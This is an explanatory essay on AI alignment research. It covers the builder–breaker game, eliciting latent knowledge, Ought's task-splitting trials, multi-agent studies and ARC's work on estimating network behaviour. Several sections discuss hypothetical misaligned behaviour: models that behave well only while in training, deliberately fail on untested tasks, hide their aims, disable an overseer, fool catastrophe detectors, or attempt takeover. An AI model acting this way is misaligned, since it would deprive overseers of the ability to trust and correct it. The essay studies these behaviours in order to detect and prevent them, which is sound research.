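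Demski used the game to explain Yudkowsky's notion of security mindset, which requires an explicit argument for safety. The builder should make as few assumptions as possible, because each one is a way for the plan to fail. The conclusion must also be a useful guarantee. Demski thought quantilizers were a good model, since their theory specifies how much optimisation the guarantee can withstand.

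A plan can also have a safety margin. Suppose three separate arguments for a plan's safety each rely on a different pair of the same three assumptions. If one assumption fails, the argument that relies on the other two can still hold. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, a single argument has an 81% chance of holding (0.9 × 0.9), while the chance that at least one holds is 97.2%. The gain would be smaller if the same oversight could undermine several assumptions, and Demski warned that people can inflate the margin by accepting weak arguments.

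He also thought that outsiders mistake breakers' objections for confident predictions. Alignment researchers often say that an AI trained on rewards might seize control of the reward signal, which they call wireheading. Demski meant that rewards cannot rule this out, because an AI that wants the reward itself does just as well in training as one that wants what the reward stands for. He considered a plan that relies on wireheading about as hopeless as one that assumes it will never happen.

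### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, replied that the game pushes people to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". They may then discard a simple method because it could fail, without finding out under what conditions it would fail.

In Turner's example, which also involves a diamond, developers first train a network to imitate people, then reward it for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. Turner guessed that at this stage the network would not be modelling its own training in detail. He argued that if the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, it would start to earn rewards by seeking diamonds, and later training would do little to develop circuits that seek the reward itself. He agreed that this argument might be wrong, but he wanted researchers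 to ask which training settings make it right or wrong. He thought breakers tended to conclude instead that basic reinforcement learning won't work.

Demski answered that the builder is free to make this argument. If it depends on something that an experiment can test, the builder can run the experiment next. Demski saw the game as a search in which players should return to a rejected idea when the alternatives look worse, and he suspected that Turner was describing a bias in how people play. Turner agreed that he was criticising the practice as he remembered it.

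They still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski doubted that tests on today's networks would reveal much about highly capable ones. He also thought that a large enough network might contain, by chance, a small circuit that models the training process, so that training would have to favour the diamond circuit over it. Turner objected that, by this reasoning, every way of scoring a network would fail, even a perfect one. He expected early training to build simple features, such as edge detectors, which would influence what the network learned next. Demski believed that developers would need training methods that examine the network's internals, advice that entrants in the ELK contest also received.

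Turner's complaint fits the first round of ELK well. Training on easy questions lost that round because it might produce a human simulator, but Christiano and his colleagues did not try to estimate how likely that was. They acknowledged that the method might work in practice, even for very intelligent systems. A developer who has to choose a method this year needs to know how likely that failure is, while someone looking for a method that will work on systems nobody has built yet has more reason to continue the game.

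*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studies a question closer to Turner's. The experimenters trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could usually recover the correct answer, even when the model's output was false. This result is encouraging for ordinary cases, but the experimenters already knew the right answers, so it doesn't test a model whose concepts have no simple human counterpart.

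### The method in 2025 and 2026

Demski's essay still has readers, and a November 2025 post of advice for researchers on the hardest problems of alignment linked to it. But more of the field's attention has moved to whether AI systems could do alignment research themselves. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automation is most promising for work that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and that conceptual research will probably be harder to evaluate. The early rounds of a builder–breaker game are conceptual research, so they would probably be harder to evaluate if AI systems played them.

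Anthropic published a study in 2026 that tested AI agents as alignment researchers. The agents had to train models out of faults such as deception and flattery, a task chosen partly because public benchmarks can measure success. The study gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise. An AI could probably produce counterexamples faster than any human breaker, but someone would still have to decide which ones are plausible, and Shah had found Christiano's standard for that hard to apply. Automation would be easier late in the game, once the builder and breaker had made their plans and objections formal enough for a computer to check.

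## What experiments and trial and error can settle

People can disagree for years about a counterexample in the builder–breaker game. In 2018 Christiano hoped to settle by experiment at least one part of his dispute with Yudkowsky, which was whether people who each see only a small piece of a hard problem can solve it together. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then trying them.

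### A test that nobody could run

Yudkowsky doubted that any number of workers who each had one day and knew only algebra could invent Hessian-free optimisation. The Hessian is a table of how the slope of a network's error surface changes in every combination of directions, and for a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries. The Hessian-free method never writes the table out. To learn how the slope changes along one direction v, it compares the slopes at two nearby points:

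Hv ≈ (∇E(w + εv) − ∇E(w)) / ε

Here w stands for the weights, E for the error and ε for a very small number. Two slope calculations replace a trillion entries. Yudkowsky had picked an idea with no obvious everyday metaphor, and he thought a person without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with one even if it existed.

Christiano answered that the obvious way to convince him was to run the experiment. He ruled out this one because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He expected that splitting could handle tasks that looked even harder to him, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder. Neither named a suitable task in that exchange.

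Human volunteers could not replace the machines, because with ten helpers per person and five levels of helpers, a single question would take 111,111 days of work, or about 300 years. A correct answer would also have been hard to interpret. Yudkowsky allowed that the workers might succeed by blindly following rules, which he considered unsafe, so the experimenters would have had to show that the workers understood what they were doing. Today's models can do original mathematics, but their training data covers Hessian-free optimisation, so a fair test would now need a discovery missing from that data.

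### Trials with people

The first trials used easier problems. Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a relay experiment with Ought, a research organisation that studied whether people can do complex thinking in self-contained pieces. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes. Each had ten minutes with the puzzle and the notes and code left by earlier programmers, then handed over to someone who had seen none of it.

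The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. One chain of 41 players failed, probably in part because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. One player recalled sometimes needing a whole turn to read the puzzle and the notes. Turns went best when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The relay took 48 hours of work in total, or about seven turns per puzzle, so many puzzles got too little time. Nobody rigorously compared the results with those of people working alone, and the players had no practice at splitting problems. The relay also tested something easier than the disputed claim, because one player could have solved a typical puzzle in an hour or so. It suggests that splitting work makes beginners less efficient, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a practised group could solve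 problems that its members couldn't solve alone.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people can check an argument one step at a time. The trials involved no machine learning, but Owain Evans, one of the researchers, wrote that the aim was to learn whether iterated amplification and debate are viable. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step without the others and estimated how likely it was to hold. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false.

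Ought collected 2,722 judgements and analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| What the argument contained | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

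These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the thresholds for combining judgements after seeing the results. Two other settings gave accuracies of 0.59 and 0.55 for the longest arguments, and calling every claim false would have scored 0.51. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle. The results also do not show that the longer arguments worked better than the shorter ones. Iterated amplification needs longer arguments to work better, because it relies on extra layers to let people judge harder questions.

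One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The reviewer had called the characters "kids" and "brats" but meant immature adults in their twenties. The clues to their age were scattered across the review, so the second expert could hardly fit them into a short quotation. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy gives a reason to expect this problem in general. People can check a formal proof line by line because they already know its language, but to follow a complex informal argument, a reader may first have to learn how its terms work, and Kosoy thinks nobody can do that from one small piece.

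The film-review trial comes closer than the relay to testing how securely people with a narrow view can evaluate an answer, a question left over from 2018. But anyone could have judged the claims it used by reading a single page. In a later online discussion, one commenter said that Ought had tended to pick tasks whose success would support a safety argument, rather than tasks whose failure would show that splitting can't work. The commenter didn't expect a small group who had never read a textbook to solve its hardest exercises, even if iterated amplification would work eventually. That view of small trials is reasonable, but it means that their failures can hardly count against Christiano.

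### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied splitting to a trained model. Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team at OpenAI. A simple program cut a book into passages. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text it was based on, so they never had to read the whole book. Without splitting, each training example would have cost over fifty times as much.

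The team ran the final test on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries from individual steps, because the mistakes at each level accumulated.

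Some of the mistakes came directly from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues thought that dividing the book better might help with some errors. They were less hopeful about a love affair or a grudge that builds through details too minor to appear in a chapter summary. A helper who could ask questions might correct the mistake about the proposal, but nobody would know to ask about those details.

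Anyone with enough time can summarise a novel, so the experiment is good evidence that splitting a task can reduce the time supervision takes. It is only weak evidence about whether splitting can produce an idea that none of the workers could have had. The experiment also left out the distillation step, in which a single model would have learned to summarise a book in one go.

### Teams of language models

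Work from 2025 and 2026 replaces the people with language models. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task the furthest, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the leading models working alone mostly failed beyond five or six disks. For each move, Meyerson and colleagues gave fresh copies of a small model a general strategy, the previous move and the current position. The copies voted until one answer was three votes ahead.

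Suppose each copy is right with probability p, there is one tempting wrong answer, and the copies make mistakes independently. With a winning margin of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At p = 0.999, using one copy per move would produce about a thousand mistakes. A margin of three raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99.9%, and the actual run had no mistakes.

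This success is an example of the possibility in Yudkowsky's dilemma that he never disputed, that workers can carry out a program they do not understand. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to separate carrying out instructions from having insights. The result matters for reliability but provides no evidence that workers could discover the strategy.

Whether a team of agents helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more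 than 45% of the time. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator that checked the members' work.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single models and teams of models the same amount of text to think in when answering questions that required several linked facts. With 500 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), a single model averaged 39.0%, a team working in sequence 37.6% and a debating team 38.0%. With 100 tokens, teams did better, but that was too little text for any useful reasoning.

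Tran and Kiela also proved a limit on what messages can add. Let C be everything a single reasoner can see, M a message based on it and Y the right answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Someone who has C can always write the message and then guess from it, so having only the message is never an advantage. The proof assumes that the single reasoner makes perfect use of everything in C. Iterated amplification is meant for questions where nobody can do that, so the theorem doesn't refute it. The experiments do suggest that splitting seldom pays for itself on questions that one model can handle. Christiano's scheme accepts that cost during training and relies on distillation to avoid it afterwards.

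In both comparisons, the team members were copies of a model that could attempt the whole task. None of the studies discussed here gave workers a problem that each would fail to solve alone even with unlimited time, so the claim that Christiano and Yudkowsky disputed in 2018 remains untested.

### The first critical try

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Much of it concerns how far people can learn about alignment from systems that are not yet dangerous. By then Christiano expected AI companies to routinely split up work. He thought early transformative systems would learn small tasks with quick feedback and combine these abilities in large projects, at first alongside many people.

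Yudkowsky argues in his list that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", because a failed attempt to align a system able to kill everyone leaves no chance to try again. Developers therefore have to do their training on systems too weak to kill everyone, and hope that the results carry over to a stronger system with options the weaker ones never had. He accepts that they could gather all sorts of information from weak systems, but doubts that it would cover the problems that matter, because some of them appear only at high levels of ability.

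His example was a system that behaves well to deceive its operators. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence of problems, about half of the others will first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce those later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky granted that this would help if they foresaw all the really dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that also worked outside the laboratory.

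Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he objected that Yudkowsky often conflated this with a different claim, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for understanding networks that they could not yet meet, and theoretical questions they could not yet answer. But they lacked pressure to make progress, since a company could build a valuable product without meeting those standards or answering those questions. Christiano thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but had a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

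He also thought researchers could study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, it will kill them, so the later problems matter only if they succeed, and they can study those problems then. This reply assumes they will have time for further study after solving deception and before the first system that could kill everyone.

In his December 2022 discussion with Alfour, Christiano gave an example of a useful experiment. An overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats to gain a reward, and researchers make the AI more capable until it could disable the overseer. If the AI behaves well until that point and then disables the overseer on its first attempt, the researchers will have reproduced a critical try without the catastrophe. Christiano expected such a result to impress AI companies. He also thought it more likely than not that researchers could study deceptive systems this way if deception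 turns out to be a real problem.

Alfour doubted that solutions developed in the laboratory would work outside it. For example, a model that takes notes on the internet could store information there, beyond the reach of tools for inspecting its network. Christiano worried that training against human evaluators might produce a system that behaves well only until it surpasses them.

The break-ins of 2026 gave developers real failures that they could rerun and study without a catastrophe, much as Christiano had expected. But Anthropic found no sign that those models were hiding their aims, so studying the incidents is poor preparation for the case Yudkowsky fears most, in which a model does hide them.

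### Gradual or sudden growth

Kosoy traced much of this disagreement to whether people expect AI progress to be gradual or sudden. If progress is gradual, developers will spend a long time with systems very similar to the first transformative ones, and what they learn should mostly carry over. If ability jumps, the last safe system may be a poor guide to the first dangerous one. This forecast also affects other disputes, including the one about pivotal acts. Shah saw a similar difference in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. He expected AI systems' rules of thumb to become steadily less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change to real planning.

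Christiano gave several reasons to expect AI ability to grow gradually. Training rewards impressive work, so it should select against systems that hide their abilities, and something slightly less impressive should come before any spectacular feat. Developers keep training the system as its ability grows, so it never has to go from low to high intelligence in one step. He also expected AI to improve itself by doing ordinary research, getting a little better at it each year rather than becoming capable of it at some special threshold. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

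Kosoy disputed parts of this, arguing that a system trained on tasks with plentiful data and then used on tasks with scarce data could deliberately fail at the latter, because training never tested it on them. She also thought AI research might be easier to automate than alignment research, since the goals of AI research are easier to specify formally.

Her main objection was that smooth growth can still lead to a sudden change. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve that stays smooth but shoots up to infinity at a definite date. Kosoy suggested that there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in mundane ways and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself. Whichever curve is higher sets the pace. With invented numbers, let ability after t years be the larger of

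20/(20 − t) and 4/(12 − t)

The first curve starts at 1 and the second at one third, and they meet in year 10, when both equal 2. Until then, anyone measuring ability sees only the first curve, which reaches infinity in year 20. When the second curve takes over, ability does not jump, but it starts to grow five times as fast, and the explosion is two years away instead of ten. Nobody could have seen this coming from the previous ten years of smooth measurements.

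A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* described a similar combination, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until a system can do research by itself, then jumps to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. On this view, a plan that uses AI researchers to build defences depends on people being able to stop at the first stage.

### Which predictions can be scored

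Events up to late 2026 mostly fit Christiano's picture of the approach. Models did useful research and visible damage before any could take over, and the leading companies have stayed within months of each other. Kim and colleagues found that average performance on six kinds of task rose steadily with the general ability of nine models, although an average can hide sudden gains on a single skill. None of this evidence can rule out Kosoy's second curve, because that curve would be most likely to take over when AI research is fully automated, which has not happened yet.

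Gradual growth can also be very fast. In 2022 Christiano expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, with a real chance that it would take only months. Even if growth is smooth, researchers may have much less time for trial and error than the word "gradual" suggests.

Christiano's 2022 post lists two of Yudkowsky's older predictions. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, and he lost when they found it in 2012, though that bet has little to do with AI. He had also expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The strongest systems of 2026 come from very large companies, so that prediction looks wrong too.

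Yudkowsky did better on the clearest forecast for which both men gave numbers. In 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky's forecasts about twice as much, but a single result at those odds is a weak basis for judging two theories of AI progress.

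Christiano's 2022 forecast about imitation is harder to judge. He thought there was perhaps an even chance that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrived. Current models first learn to imitate text and then learn a great deal from rewards, so each side could claim some support.

No one can test Yudkowsky's central claim, that existing methods will fail on the first system able to kill everyone, before such a system exists. If developers align that system, people can count the result against him, but if they fail in the way he expects, nobody will survive to record the failure.

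## From training schemes to explaining neural networks

Developers can't safely test how a model will act once it is able to take over, because a failed test would be a takeover, so they would have to predict its behaviour beforehand. Since the ELK contest, Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has turned to this problem and now spends less effort on proposing training schemes. Its researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation, and then to calculate how it would behave in untested situations.

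### What outputs cannot show

In the ELK game, the honest reporter and the dishonest one could give the same answer to every training question and differ only in how they arrived at it. Whole models can differ in the same way. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training inputs. A model that wants to help and one that behaves well only because it believes it is in training can have the same loss, so reducing the loss doesn't favor one over the other.

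In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's 2026 announcement, a reader asked why a model that games its training would not learn to game ARC's explanations as well. ARC replied that an ordinary loss cannot depend on what the model does outside training, so developers have to bet that good behaviour will carry over. Most alignment research tries to make that more likely by adjusting details of training. ARC wants a loss that also includes an estimate of how the model would behave in situations that developers can't reproduce in a laboratory. That loss could penalise a dishonest model that had not yet misbehaved. ARC would still check the method against hypothetical models that are trying to get a low loss for bad reasons, much as a breaker would.

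In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer sets out the full plan, speaking only for himself. While a network trains, a second process records the structure that appears in its weights. An estimator combines this record with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and calculates how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Training then adjusts the weights to lower that probability, without anyone first having to see an example of a catastrophe.

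The idea took several years to reach this form. In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues asked whether there is a general way to estimate mathematical quantities by deduction, without a full proof. ARC had no benchmark for such estimates until 2025, when it set the goal of beating random sampling, the usual way to find out what a network does on average. Anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling, whereas the judges of the ELK contest had to decide whether a counterexample was plausible.

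### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's research rests on the belief that if a calculation gives a result that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it that someone could find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle.

One of Winer's examples is a reversible circuit, which never turns two different strings of N bits into the same string and so shuffles the 2^N possible strings. A random reversible circuit should behave roughly like a random shuffle. With three bits there are 8 strings and 8! = 40,320 possible shuffles, so the chance that a random circuit leaves every string unchanged is about one in 40,320. With ten bits, the chance is less than one in 10^2,600. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for an explanation, for instance that its second half undoes its first half.

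The principle says that when a rough argument fails badly, a better argument accounts for the failure. Christiano gives the example of a search method that a mathematician expects to work 1% of the time but that works 99% of the time. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood what was going on. Neural networks are the exception. If he gives GPT-5.6 maths problems generated at random, he can measure how many it solves, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing the network.

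The history of mathematics is encouraging but selective evidence because, as Christiano himself has remarked, academics typically pick problems that are tractable. The principle also implies only that an explanation exists, and that explanation might be too long to be useful or too hard to find.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple safety plan. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that investigates whatever the main model produces. They search for inputs that lead the main model to set off the detector, then train the model to stop doing so. One weakness is that a clever enough model could fool the detector. Another is that if catastrophes are rare, random inputs will almost never produce one, so the developers can't tell how likely they are.

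Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding one by random sampling takes about 10^18 trials, or roughly 32,000 years at a million trials a second. Someone who knows how the detector works can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately, with about a million trials each, and multiply the results. That takes about three million trials, or three seconds.

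The saving depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. If some mechanism in the model made them occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A scheming model might well contain such a mechanism. Winer makes a related point about analysing a network one neuron at a time. No single neuron can be deceptive, but neurons can interact to produce deception, so the analysis has to divide the network into parts that are simple and can't produce deception together.

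ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with weights θ, and let π be an explanation of its structure, no longer than some fixed multiple of the weights. The conjecture is that every network design has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, for which

average of (G − m)² ≤ ε² × average of v

Here m is the network's true average output in a randomly chosen context, and v is how much its output varies there. Both averages run over contexts because if G had to answer only one question, π could simply contain the answer. A sampler that tries 1/ε² inputs has an expected squared error equal to the right-hand side, and G may use about as much computing time as that sampler.

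G must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means it never assumes that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a network reads 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the first hundred inputs tested all give 1. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator with no better explanation would keep the estimate of 0 for every input it hasn't checked and answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. This is sensible for a model that may behave well only when it is being tested, though it looks perverse for an ordinary program. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists and that G would give the right answer once given it.

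Such a cautious estimator could keep up with sampling by using the network's structure. ARC imagines a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, where a rough argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 trials. The difference might arise because only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that identifies those bits, the estimator would run the 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. Networks without such structure leave little room for improvement, so ARC claims only that, in general, G can match sampling. ARC expects G to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

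Because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it, a second version of the conjecture is that a process running alongside training can build the explanation in about the same time as training takes. If the process took exactly as long as training, the overhead would be a factor of two, far below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano considered almost hopeless in 2018. But the conjecture allows any fixed multiple of the training time, so the real overhead could be larger.

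ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the conjecture in full, but researchers can test it on one kind of network at a time.

### Estimates for random networks

ARC's clearest result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes networks with random weights and estimates each one's average output over random inputs without running it on any input. Christiano is a senior author of the paper.

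Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones describe how much each unit varies and how pairs of units vary together. Higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method can directly calculate how multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants. The layer's nonlinear step is harder, so the method replaces it with a series of polynomials and drops the terms that matter least when the network is wide. Finally, it takes the average from the last layer's cumulants.

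The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of units in each layer and K is the highest order of cumulant that the program tracks. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight. To reach a squared error of about ε², the computing time grows as

- n²/ε² for random sampling
- n/ε² for the best version of cumulant propagation

The advantage therefore grows with the width of the network. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of any fixed depth whose nonlinear steps are polynomials, as long as the target error is small enough. They then tested networks 256 units wide with the nonlinear step most common in practice, using the average of about 17 billion samples as the true answer. With two hidden layers, their method did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, and with four layers about 10 to 100 times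 better. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Comparing operation counts also favors the method, because the present code often takes longer to run than sampling does.

Rare events matter more for safety. In another test, the network's last step produced a 1 only when a value exceeded a high threshold. Once the probability of that falls below 1/N, sampling N inputs gives a worse estimate than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need.

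Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one with random weights. The small network learned, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. ARC hopes that training on such estimates will eventually teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training data, because the estimate would include the disaster's probability.

These results are good evidence for the conjecture in the case of networks with random weights. But such networks have learned nothing and have no aims to hide, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method could catch a deceptive model.

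### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so ARC can now handle the starting point. It still needs a way to update the estimate after each small step of training, which it expects to be much harder. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the estimator would need advice about which ones matter.

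The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on very small trained networks gives an idea of how hard neural networks are to explain. One network in *AlgZoo* (2026) has 10 parameters and picks which of two numbers is the second largest, with about one error in 13,000 tries. The researchers explained its accuracy by checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters and comparing a few quantities that depend on them. They score an explanation by how many bits of surprise it leaves, and a check that could equally well have gone either way counts as one bit. Signs and sizes add 14 bits, four comparisons add 4, and two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in about 2,000, add another 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training needed to produce the network, so ARC counts this network as fully explained.

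ARC also thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but it has failed to understand one with 432. That network finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One of these tracks the largest of the numbers before the latest one. They also designed a network by hand that uses the same idea and is right 99% of the time. But the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not use what they knew to produce an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that matched sampling.

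One commenter under *Returning to ARC* claimed to have fully explained the 432-parameter network with a private tool. The commenter's figure for the network's accuracy, 0.953019, matched a sampling estimate to six decimal places. Two independent figures would rarely agree so closely unless the sample was enormous, which suggests that both came from the same inputs. ARC is looking for an estimate that does not depend on running the network on those inputs.

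Other researchers are more hopeful about reading networks directly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, that would be very useful for investigating misbehaviour, but it would not meet ARC's standard, because the 432-parameter network shows that someone can understand several neurons and still be unable to predict how often the whole network is right.

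By mid-November 2026, the newest research post on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) website was still Winer's June overview, which reported no solution for trained networks. ARC had also invited outsiders to improve its estimators for random networks. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes the contest, which had at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Real data, hidden structure and the meaning of catastrophe

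The researchers chose the distribution of inputs to the random networks, but nobody can write down the distribution of requests that people send to a chatbot. Winer says deduction can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so an estimator has to learn this from examples. He thinks that is safe because nature has not been optimised to deceive anyone, whereas gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to its trainers. ARC would therefore learn about the world by sampling and about the model by analysis, though it had spent very little time on the details.

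Another difficulty comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to get around this by watching training and noting each piece of structure as it forms. If watching training is necessary, an inspector who receives only a finished model could never be sure what is in it, so the method would depend on developers applying it from the start of training.

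The part of the plan closest to ELK has made the least progress. ARC hoped that someone who understood why a model does well could notice when it did well for an unusual reason, such as a thief tampering with a camera feed to make it look right. Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture and that he can't say how it would work. This part of the plan is mostly "on the back burner". ARC still has to explain how an estimator could refer to the diamond itself and not just to pictures of it. Its tentative idea is to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. The reply under *Returning to ARC* called this idea "far from a complete story".

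The estimator also needs a mathematical definition of what counts as a catastrophe. One commenter argued that no analysis of a network could supply this, because alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves and the circumstances. The same action might be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another. ARC came closest to answering this in a different thread. People could use its estimator to assess how likely it is that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins, although the estimator would never report that a model "is trying to take over". This approach relies on people's later judgement, so it would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to align a model to. Kosoy prefers to build agents with goals that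 people know how to specify, which would deal with this problem first.

Readers raised other doubts. One asked whether the method could handle AI systems that keep learning after release, and another asked about many agents interacting over a long time. A third pointed out that a compact explanation of how a model does something impressive might help developers build a cheaper model that does the same, a danger MIRI had cited when it stopped publishing most of its results. Someone else dismissed the plan as a bet that P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly find any answer it can quickly check. ARC replied that the plan might well fail but has nothing to do with P = NP. The conjecture is narrower because the explaining process has access to every step of training and doesn't have to start from the finished network.

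David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, examined several obstacles in a series of posts in 2025. Winer replies that the series came out before much of what ARC now considers central. That is fair for the work on sampling, but by Winer's own account, several parts of the plan had barely started a year later.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduces the program to two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely to be right. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians managed to both find and explain interesting patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, so perhaps it can find the explanations too.

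He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%, counting only success that comes before superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, make this work for models trained on real data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Given the low chance of success, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce that risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

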